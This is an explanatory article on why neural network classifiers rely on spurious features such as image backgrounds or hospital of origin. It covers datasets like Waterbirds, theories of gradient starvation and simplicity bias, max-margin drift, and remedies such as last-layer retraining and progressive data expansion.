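# Feature Learning under Spurious Correlations: Why Standard Training Underuses Core Features, and What Retraining the Last Layer Can Fix

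## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a spurious feature?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Machine learning fits this function to labelled examples, and the function can come to use any property of the inputs that helps predict the labels in those examples. Such a property may determine the label or only tend to occur with it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most photographs of the tench, a freshwater fish, in the ImageNet collection show an angler holding it. A person in the picture is therefore good evidence for the label "tench" in this collection, even though a photograph of a tench without a person should get the same label.

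A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label, here the fish itself. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A classifier relies on a spurious feature to the extent that its predictions change when that feature changes and the core feature stays the same.

Ordinary testing rarely exposes this reliance, because developers usually test on a random part of their data that they set aside before training. The spurious feature accompanies the label about as often in that part as in the training data, so a classifier that relies on it still scores well. To study the problem, researchers need data in which they know the value of the spurious feature for every example, as well as the label.

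### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built such a dataset from two older ones. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, using its pixel-level outlines, and pasted them onto landscapes from the Places collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the remaining 5% of each have the opposite background. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

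A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) lists the group sizes, which appear below next to the accuracy of a rule that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
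|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95% |

(Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers against the group names in a different order, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group. This looks like a slip, since Sagawa and colleagues identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land.)

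The background-only rule predicts "waterbird" for every image with a water background and "landbird" for every image with a land background. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, which is also the correlation strength of the dataset. These 4,555 images make up the two majority groups, which follow the correlation. The rule misclassifies every image in the two minority groups, which break it.

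A classifier that recognises birds and ignores backgrounds, but misclassifies one image in twenty at random, also has an average accuracy of 95%. The two classifiers differ in worst-group accuracy (WGA), the lowest test accuracy over all groups. WGA is 0% for the background-only rule and about 95% for the classifier that recognises birds.

The average accuracies reported for Waterbirds in this literature are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because a 5% share of a small test set would leave too few images to measure accuracy on the minority groups. The background-only rule would get a plain average of 50% on such a set. The researchers instead weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which gives the rule 95%. "Average accuracy" on Waterbirds therefore estimates how well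 the classifier would do on more data like the training set. The balanced validation set is the usual source of held-out data for retraining a last layer, though most applications lack one, as Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge.

Reliance on a spurious feature comes in degrees, and trained networks rely on the background less than the background-only rule does. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds in the standard way, starting from pretrained weights. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its WGA was 60.0%. That WGA is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, but it is well above the 0% that the background-only rule would get, so the network made some use of the bird.

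### What standard training minimises

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the network weights θ with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an input, y its label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Groups do not occur in the formula, but they enter through their sizes. If n_g is the number of examples in group g and L_g their mean loss, the same average is

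$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

On Waterbirds, landbirds on land have a weight of 73% in this sum and waterbirds on land a weight of 1.2%. A change to the network that lowers the mean loss on landbirds on land by one unit therefore reduces the sum even if it raises the mean loss on waterbirds on land by sixty units. Using the background is consistent with the ERM objective, because the background is useful information on data with this mixture of groups. Sagawa and colleagues proposed group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the weighted sum and needs group labels for the training data.

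### Pneumonia and the hospital

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to provoke the failure, but the best-known case in data not designed for that purpose comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The gap arose partly because many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for their X-ray, and partly because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive when the radiologist had raised pneumonia as a possibility.

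Whatever its origin, the gap makes the hospital a strong spurious feature. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images. On images from one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

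Later authors, including Kirichenko and colleagues, cite this work as a case of networks that detected pneumonia from metal tokens. Radiology technicians place such a token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and its appearance differs between hospitals. The evidence that the pneumonia networks used the tokens is less direct than these citations suggest. The heatmaps that highlight a token come from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. That network was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so the network did not need the token.

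In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, held the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the trained network had an AUC of 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899, while the Indiana AUC was 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia (the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730). But the rise on the pooled images is well outside the noise, and the obvious explanation is the different split between hospitals. The pneumonia networks did use the hospital of origin, though it remains open whether they recognised it by the token, the scanner or the image compression.

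### Missing or underweighted

A low WGA on its own does not tell a developer what to repair. A neural network classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which comprises all layers up to the final vector of features, turns the input x into a list of numbers e(x). The last layer is a linear classifier: it multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With two classes this is the form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

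$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top e(x) + b)}}$$

The last layer learns only the weights w and the constant b. The classifier predicts class 1 when the score wᵀe(x) + b is positive.

Izmailov and colleagues trace worst-group performance to two factors, the quality with which the feature extractor represents the core feature and the weight that this feature gets in the last layer. A toy version of Waterbirds makes the difference plain. Suppose the final vector has only two entries: c, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and s, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. With b = 0 the score is

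$$w_c\, c + w_s\, s$$

In the majority groups, c and s are equal, so any positive weights give the right answer. In the minority groups, c and s have opposite signs, so the answer is right only if w_c exceeds w_s. A last layer with w_c = 1 and w_s = 2 misclassifies every minority image, even though the final vector encodes the kind of bird without error. Swapping the two weights makes the classifier label every image correctly.

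Suppose instead that the feature extractor has discarded all information about the bird, so the vector contains only s. A waterbird in a forest and a landbird in a forest then produce the same vector and get the same prediction, which must be wrong for one of them. No choice of last-layer weights can fix this, so the feature extractor itself has to change.

Both toy networks have a WGA of 0%, and they cannot be told apart by their predictions. Researchers distinguish such cases by measuring decodability, which is how accurately a new linear classifier can predict a feature from the final vector. They freeze the feature extractor, discard the old last layer, and fit a logistic regression to the vectors of held-out images in which all groups are equally large, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. The new classifier's accuracy on the worst group of the test set then indicates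 how well the vector encodes the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues use the same procedure as a repair, which they call Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). Izmailov and colleagues also run it with the background as the target to measure how well the vector encodes the spurious feature.

The division is less clean in a real network than in the toy example. The final vector may contain only part of the core feature, or a noisy version of it. A network can also have both defects at once. The measure uses a linear classifier, so information that the vector contains only in nonlinear form counts as missing. This is reasonable here because a last layer could not use that information either.

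### The other datasets

Six more datasets recur in the experiments, and "spurious" does not mean quite the same thing in all of them. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond, with gender as the spurious feature. Non-blond women make up 44% of the training images, non-blond men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%. Because 98% of the men are not blond but a woman may well be either, a rule that used gender alone would be right on only 55% of the images. The group at risk is the 1,387 blond men.

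Two datasets contain text, and researchers usually train BERT, a pretrained language model, on them. In MultiNLI, the classifier receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the contradictions with words such as "no" or "never", and 76% of the training pairs with such a word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. In CivilComments, the classifier decides whether an online comment is toxic. The spurious feature is a mention of a gender, a religion or another of eight listed identities, and 16% of comments with such a mention are toxic, compared with 8% of those without. Kirichenko and colleagues score this dataset on 16 overlapping groups and Izmailov and colleagues on four coarser ones, so their WGA figures are not comparable.

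In WILDS-FMOW, the classifier sorts satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. The groups are defined by world region alone, not by label. Europe supplies 45% of the training images, while Africa and Oceania supply 2% each. Region is not a misleading cue that a good classifier would ignore. A low WGA can result simply from too few training examples, or from changes over time, since the training images predate 2016 and the test images are from 2016 or later.

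CXR-14 is a collection of chest X-rays, used here to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many of the sick patients have already been treated with a chest drain. Zech and colleagues warned that a network which detects the drain could miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who need the diagnosis. Izmailov and colleagues found no healthy patients with a drain in the data, so relying on the drain causes no errors on healthy patients, and the data cannot be balanced across all four combinations of disease and drain status. They report the lower of two AUC values, one for sick patients with a drain and one for those without.

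The Dominoes images are synthetic, so the experimenter has full control over them. Kirichenko and colleagues built each image by placing a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second small picture, which shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. The lower picture determines the label and the digit on top is the spurious feature, with a correlation strength of 95%, 99% or 100%. At 100% the minority groups are empty, so either picture alone predicts every training label perfectly, and minimizing the average loss does not favor the lower picture over the top one.

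## Why does gradient descent learn the simple feature first?

When neither feature gives a lower average loss than the other, as in the Dominoes images with a correlation strength of 100%, the course of training determines which one the network uses. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The network learns a feature earlier if it lowers the loss quickly in the first steps, and this head start slows the learning of the other features.

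### One error signal for all features

The effect already appears in a linear classifier with two inputs, a spurious feature x_s and a core feature x_c. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score w_s x_s + w_c x_c. The margin of an example is m = y(w_s x_s + w_c x_c). It is positive if the prediction is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. The logistic loss of one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its average L over the training data has the gradient

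$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \text{mean of } \; y\,x_j\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Each step of gradient descent changes w_j by this mean times the learning rate. The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. It depends only on the example's total margin, so it is the same for both features. By the chain rule, σ(−m) also scales the example's contribution to the gradient of every weight in a deep network. Once one feature has given an example a large margin, that example therefore contributes little to learning other features.

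Suppose the spurious feature is +3 or −3 and agrees with the label 95% of the time, while the core feature is +1 or −1 and always agrees. With both weights at zero, the gradient has magnitude 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 1.35 for the spurious weight and 0.5 for the core weight. A larger input makes its weight move faster and also turns each unit of weight into more margin. On majority examples, the margin from the spurious feature therefore grows 8.1 times as fast as the margin from the core feature (3 × 1.35 against 0.5). If both features had a scale of 1, the gradient magnitudes would be 0.45 and 0.5, and the margin from the core feature would grow faster.

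Now let the spurious weight grow to 1 while the core weight is still zero. (In practice the core weight would have grown a little too.)

| Correlation strength | Spurious weight | Majority margin | Minority margin | Pull on spurious weight | Pull on core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1 | 3 | −3 | −0.008 | 0.093 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | no examples | 1.50 | 0.50 |
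| 100% | 1 | 3 | no examples | 0.142 | 0.047 |

At 95%, the majority examples contribute 0.045 to the core pull of 0.093 and the minority examples contribute 0.048, so a twentieth of the data supplies about half the pull. The minority examples also stop the spurious weight from growing. The pull on that weight reaches zero at a margin of log 19, or about 2.94, where the large errors on a few examples balance the small errors on many. The pull on the core weight then stays at roughly 0.095, a fifth of its initial value, for as long as the core weight is small. At 100%, no examples counteract the growth of the spurious weight, so it keeps growing and the core pull falls towards zero.

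### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It suggests that a network concentrates on the features that occur often in its data, which keeps it from fitting the quirks of single examples but also from learning rare but very informative features. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They claim that training with cross-entropy (the logistic loss is its two-class case) can reach a low loss using only some of the predictive features, without learning the rest.

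One experiment trains a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. When no straight line separates the two classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. After the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate the classes by a narrow gap, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

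The theorem holds under narrower conditions than the claim. It concerns networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, which are so wide that their weights hardly change in training and their output is approximately a linear function of those changes. The task has two classes, the loss includes a small penalty on the squared weights, and two features interact weakly. A "feature" here is a direction that a singular value decomposition extracts from the network's gradients at initialisation, and its strength s is the corresponding singular value. Let z₂* be the trained network's response to the weaker of two features. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that

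$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_2^*}{\mathrm{d} s_1^2} < 0 \quad \text{if } s_1^2 > s_2^2$$

Strengthening the stronger feature weakens the final response to the weaker one. This result describes the end point of penalised training, so it doesn't show how fast each feature is learned. It also doesn't explain how networks build new features, because features in the NTK regime are fixed from the start. These directions need not correspond to a bird or a background.

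As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's outputs ŷ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i \hat y_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^{\,2}$$

The penalty changes the shared factor in the gradient from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − λm. This factor is zero at a finite margin and negative beyond it, so the loss is now lowest when all examples have the same moderate margin, rather than when some have very large ones. The model then uses other features if the dominant feature is stronger in some examples than in others and cannot give them all this margin by itself. The penalty would not help in the two-feature example at 100% correlation. The spurious feature is equally strong in every example there, so it can give them all this margin by itself, after which both pulls are zero.

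Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. On images that showed only colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network, but it was much less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised WGA from 40.4% to 83.2%, while group DRO, which needs group labels, reached 87.8%. Both results depend on favourable tuning. The researchers tuned all methods on Colored MNIST with access to the test environment, and on CelebA they used a variant of the penalty with four separately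 tuned settings.

### Networks that ignore the harder feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examines how completely a network can neglect harder features, using datasets whose features can be ranked by difficulty. In a "linear" coordinate, all positive examples lie on one side and all negative examples on the other. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate in five separate regions, so a classifier needs a boundary with four linear pieces. One dataset combines a single linear coordinate with many 5-slab coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself.

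Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by shuffling the values of chosen coordinates across examples, which removes their relation to the label. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the slab coordinates at once changed neither performance nor the distribution of output scores. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in one experiment it held with 249 slab coordinates and a single linear one. Networks trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

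The image version, MNIST-CIFAR, has the same design as the car-and-truck version of Dominoes at a correlation strength of 100%. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, used the digit to classify every image correctly and ignored the photograph, although one of these architectures reaches 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

In these datasets the easy feature predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues also tested a case where it is less accurate than the alternatives. A noisy linear coordinate predicts the label correctly on at most 95% of examples, while 7-slab coordinates predict it perfectly. The trained networks reached a test accuracy of 94% to 95%, which fell to chance when the linear coordinate was shuffled. Their training accuracy was above 98%, higher than the linear coordinate alone allows, so they presumably memorised many of the remaining examples instead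 of learning the slabs. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome.

Shah and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and noise. After a constant number of steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are large and the weights on the slab coordinate have barely changed. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches one, so starvation is more abrupt than with the logistic loss.

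*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes how general the result on images is. It returns to MNIST-CIFAR and reports that networks do take the photograph into account when the top ranks of their spectrum are treated as the most important features. Shuffling tests show only what the predictions depend on. Testing whether the final vector still encodes the photograph requires decoding experiments, which Kirichenko and colleagues ran on Dominoes.

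### A small advantage that compounds

In the linear example, one weight starts out growing 2.7 times as fast as the other. Nonlinear networks can make such a difference almost total. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) prove this for a small convolutional network in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*.

Each input in their model consists of three patches in arbitrary order. One contains the core feature with strength β_c and the sign of the label. Another contains the spurious feature with strength β_s and a sign that agrees with the label at correlation strength α. The third is random noise. The network has two layers, a cubic activation function and small random initial weights, and it learns by plain gradient descent on the logistic loss. Deng and colleagues track x, the overlap between a filter of the network and a feature. Up to constants and logarithmic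 factors, it grows in early training as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A x_t^2$$

where η is the learning rate and A is at least β_s³(2α − 1) for the spurious feature and at most β_c³ for the core feature. Because the growth depends on x squared, a feature speeds up as the network learns it. Take β_s = 2, β_c = 1, α = 0.95 and a starting overlap of 0.01 for both features. In continuous time the spurious overlap would become infinite at about 14 units of time, by which point the core overlap has risen from 0.01 to 0.0116. (The logistic loss prevents real infinity, since the factor σ(−m) shrinks as margins grow.)

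The theorem states that the network has learned the spurious feature and almost nothing of the core feature at this stage, so its average accuracy equals α and its WGA is 0%. It applies if

$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(2\alpha - 1)$$

At α = 0.95, a spurious feature satisfies this condition if it is 4% stronger than the core feature, whereas at α = 0.6 it must be 71% stronger. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first even on very unbalanced data, which Deng and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with α = 0.98. The theorem covers only this early stage of training.

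A balanced training set has α = 0.5, so the right-hand side is zero and the pulls of the majority and minority examples on the spurious feature cancel. Deng and colleagues used this to design a training method called progressive data expansion (PDE). PDE first trains the network for a few epochs on a subset with all groups the same size. It then adds the remaining data in small random batches while keeping the optimiser's momentum, a running average of past gradients that should carry the network further towards the core feature. The table gives WGA from their own runs.

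| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (16 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.7% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |

Most of the gain over standard training comes from the balanced start, as the second row shows. PDE needs group labels for the training data and lowers average accuracy (from 97.1% to 92.4% on Waterbirds). It trains quickly, taking about 9 epochs on Waterbirds against 92 for group DRO. The evidence that momentum matters is mixed. On Waterbirds, WGA dropped quickly when the researchers reset the momentum after the balanced stage. On synthetic data, the reset lowered WGA by only half a point (from 93.0% to 92.5%), while adding all the remaining data at once lowered it by almost 19 points.

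### What the minority examples change

The linear example suggests that a few minority examples are enough to sustain learning of the core feature, but the theorem of Deng and colleagues covers only the part of training before those examples could have an effect. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow training for longer. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these numbers predicts the label on its own. The third number is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label except in a minority share λ of the examples. They train both layers of a two-layer network together, using the logistic loss and fresh random batches.

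In the first phase both features grow exponentially, but the spurious feature starts out larger by a factor of about √d. It is a single number, so it gives a useful gradient before the network has combined the two numbers that make up the XOR feature. At the end of this phase the majority margins are positive, and the minority margins are negative and about as large. The second phase takes up most of training, and in it the growth of the XOR feature shrinks exponentially as the average margin increases. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even after as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows.

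For a fixed minority share they offer simulations and an idealised calculation. With d = 100 and a 10% minority, the XOR feature remained suppressed. With larger minorities several neurons picked it up after about 500 steps, and the network ended up with separate groups of neurons for the two features, without forgetting the spurious one. The calculation reduces the network to one neuron. Its spurious margin settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), the same balance point as in the linear example, and the core feature then grows at the rate

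$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

If the core component starts at 0.01, it overtakes the spurious one after about 18 units of time with a 5% minority, 59 units with 1% and 404 units with 0.1%. The ratios between these times are more informative than the times themselves, because the reduction drops many terms of the full dynamics. The ratios indicate why a training run of ordinary length might recover the core feature at one correlation strength and miss it at a slightly higher one.

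*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) provides evidence from photographs. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, showed it the bird and the background separately, using cut-outs from the images of landbirds on land. The scores for the background alone converged much faster than those for the bird alone. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because a network may respond oddly to cut-outs, which it never saw in training. Their theorem, again for the NTK regime, requires β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. This condition compares the initial pulls as in the linear example, without the cubes introduced by Deng and colleagues' activation function. When it holds, the loss rises above its starting value on minority examples and falls below it on majority examples for some initial period.

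The optimiser and its settings also matter, but the findings are mixed. On Colored MNIST, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) observed single large updates that reset a neuron's growing use of the spurious feature, and attributed these updates to errors on minority examples. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that the optimiser Adam used the core feature more than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did on a synthetic task. But Adam did not help in Pezeshki and colleagues' two-dimensional example, and Shah and colleagues saw the same extreme bias with several optimisers.

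### Rival meanings of "simple"

These works all predict that networks favor the simple feature, but they measure simplicity differently. Shah and colleagues count the linear pieces of the best decision boundary. Deng and colleagues, like Fazla and Hashemi, use the strength of the feature in the input, which is similar to the scale of 3 in the linear example. Pezeshki and colleagues define strength as the singular value of a direction in the network's gradients. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) object that this last measure mixes how reliably a feature indicates the label (predictivity) with how easily a network can extract it (availability).

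The researchers use synthetic data to separate how predictive a feature is from how available it is. A feature becomes more available if it is larger or occurs in more copies, and less available if it passes through random nonlinear layers before reaching the network. They measure shortcut bias by how much more a trained network relies on the less predictive feature than the statistically best classifier does. Networks preferred the less predictive feature when its scale was sufficiently larger, and deeper networks did so more strongly. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably.

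Linear models showed little such bias. This is consistent with the linear example above because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap. With overlapping classes, the logistic loss has a single best solution, and rescaling an input only changes its weight to compensate. Scale therefore affects the course of training but not the solution it approaches. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, no finite best solution exists, so scale continues to matter and max-margin arguments apply.

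Hermann and colleagues show that, in the NTK regime, a two-layer ReLU network favors the feature with the larger product of scale and μ, a number that grows with predictivity. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time therefore beats a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's scale is 1.24 times the core feature's. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

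Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by description length. Their ideal learner picks the rule that minimises the combined length of its description and the list of its errors. Correcting a rule that is right 95% of the time takes about 0.29 bits per example, or roughly 1,370 bits for a training set the size of Waterbirds. The learner therefore prefers a perfect core feature if describing it takes fewer than that many extra bits. Because the list of errors grows with the training set, more data makes the learner more likely to choose the core feature, unless the correlation strength is 100% and there are no errors to correct. They report that networks followed the predicted sequence of features on a semi-synthetic benchmark.

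| Work | A feature is simple if | Which feature wins |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | its boundary has few linear pieces | the one with fewer pieces, even if it is less predictive |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | its singular value at initialisation is large | the one with the larger value, which weakens the other |
| Deng and colleagues | its strength β is large | the spurious one if β_s³(2α − 1) > β_c³ |
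| Hermann and colleagues | it is large or repeated, and needs little nonlinear processing | depends on availability and predictivity together |
| Marty and colleagues | its description is short | depends on the number of training examples |

The definitions lead to different predictions. In the data of Deng and colleagues, both features are linear, so the number of pieces cannot distinguish them, and strength determines which is learned first. When a faint linear feature appears alongside a strong slab feature, the piece count predicts that the linear feature is learned first, while scale predicts the slab. The theorem of Shah and colleagues supports the piece count, since it holds even when the linear coordinate separates the classes by a much smaller margin than the slab does. Hermann and colleagues recognise both influences but give no common unit for comparing them.

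The noisy linear coordinate is another point of conflict. Shah and colleagues found that networks preferred it to perfectly predictive slabs, even with enough examples to learn the slabs in isolation. Marty and colleagues would predict that the networks switch to the slabs at some larger number of examples. Repeating the experiment with more data could test this.

None of these measures can be computed directly from a photograph. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 relies on the background more than its predictivity warrants, and Hermann and colleagues infer from this that the background is more available than the bird. That inference would be circular on its own, but they also changed the availability directly. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on images where bird and background disagree. Size and colour are therefore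 the best-supported explanation for this dataset.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses another measure, based on frequency. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks first learn what occurs most often in the data and have no preference for simplicity as such. The circle and the square are a problem for this view, because both appear in every image and the network still favours the larger one. But a larger shape repeats its colour over more pixels, so frequency could still explain the result.

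## Why does the network keep relying on the spurious feature once it fits the data?

In the linear example with a correlation strength of 95%, longer training helps because the minority examples keep increasing the core weight until the core feature outweighs the spurious one. But that example has only two inputs, so a larger core weight is the only way to fit the minority. The final vector of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries, and much of their variation from image to image is unrelated to the kind of bird. A classifier can use this incidental variation to fit the 56 waterbirds on land individually. Once it has done so, very little gradient remains to strengthen the core feature.

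### The drift towards the largest margin

Training still changes the weights after this point. A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every training example right. On such data the logistic loss has no lowest point, because doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss again. The weights therefore grow for as long as training continues, and only their direction can settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which solves

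$$\min_{w}\ \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

This happens because, at large margins, the loss gives each example an influence on the gradient of about e^(−m), where m is the example's margin. An example with a margin of 10 therefore has about 22,000 times the influence of one with a margin of 20, so late training almost entirely raises the smallest margins. The theorem covers linear classifiers on fixed inputs and, in a restricted setting, a single layer of a deep network. It fits the last layer best, if the feature vectors are treated as fixed.

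Theorists usually consider this drift an advantage. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, uses it to explain why logistic regression generalises, since classifiers with large margins have good bounds on their test error. But those bounds apply to average error on new data of the same kind, so a classifier can satisfy them and still fail on a small group.

### What the shortcut costs

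The max-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights of all classifiers with margins of at least one, so we can compare two ways of fitting the data by this sum. Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1 and always equals the label, while the spurious feature is +5 or −5. Each example also has a noise vector with a squared norm of 400, and the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal.

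A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so the squared norm of its weights is 1. One that uses only the spurious feature needs a weight of 0.2 to give the majority examples a margin of 1, so its squared norm is 0.04, but it gives the minority examples a margin of −1. To raise one of them to +1, the classifier can add 0.005 times that example's noise vector, with the sign of its label, to the noise weights. This changes the example's score by 0.005 × 400 = 2, barely changes other scores, and adds 0.005² × 400 = 0.01 to the squared norm. The classifier has then memorised the example, because it classifies it correctly using a pattern that occurs in no other example. With k minority examples, the shortcut has a squared norm of 0.04 + 0.01k, which is less than 1 when k is below 96.

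These are pure strategies, and the true optimum mixes them. If the spurious feature supplies a share s of the majority margin and the core feature supplies the rest, the cost is

$$(1-s)^2 + 0.04\,s^2 + 0.01\,k\,s^2, \qquad \text{with its minimum at} \quad s = \frac{1}{1.04 + 0.01k}$$

A new minority example has a noise vector that was not in the training data, so the example's margin averages only (1 − s) − s.

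| Minority examples | Cost of core feature alone | Cost of shortcut alone | Spurious share s in the best mix | Average margin of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.88 | −0.75 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| 96 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 2.04 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

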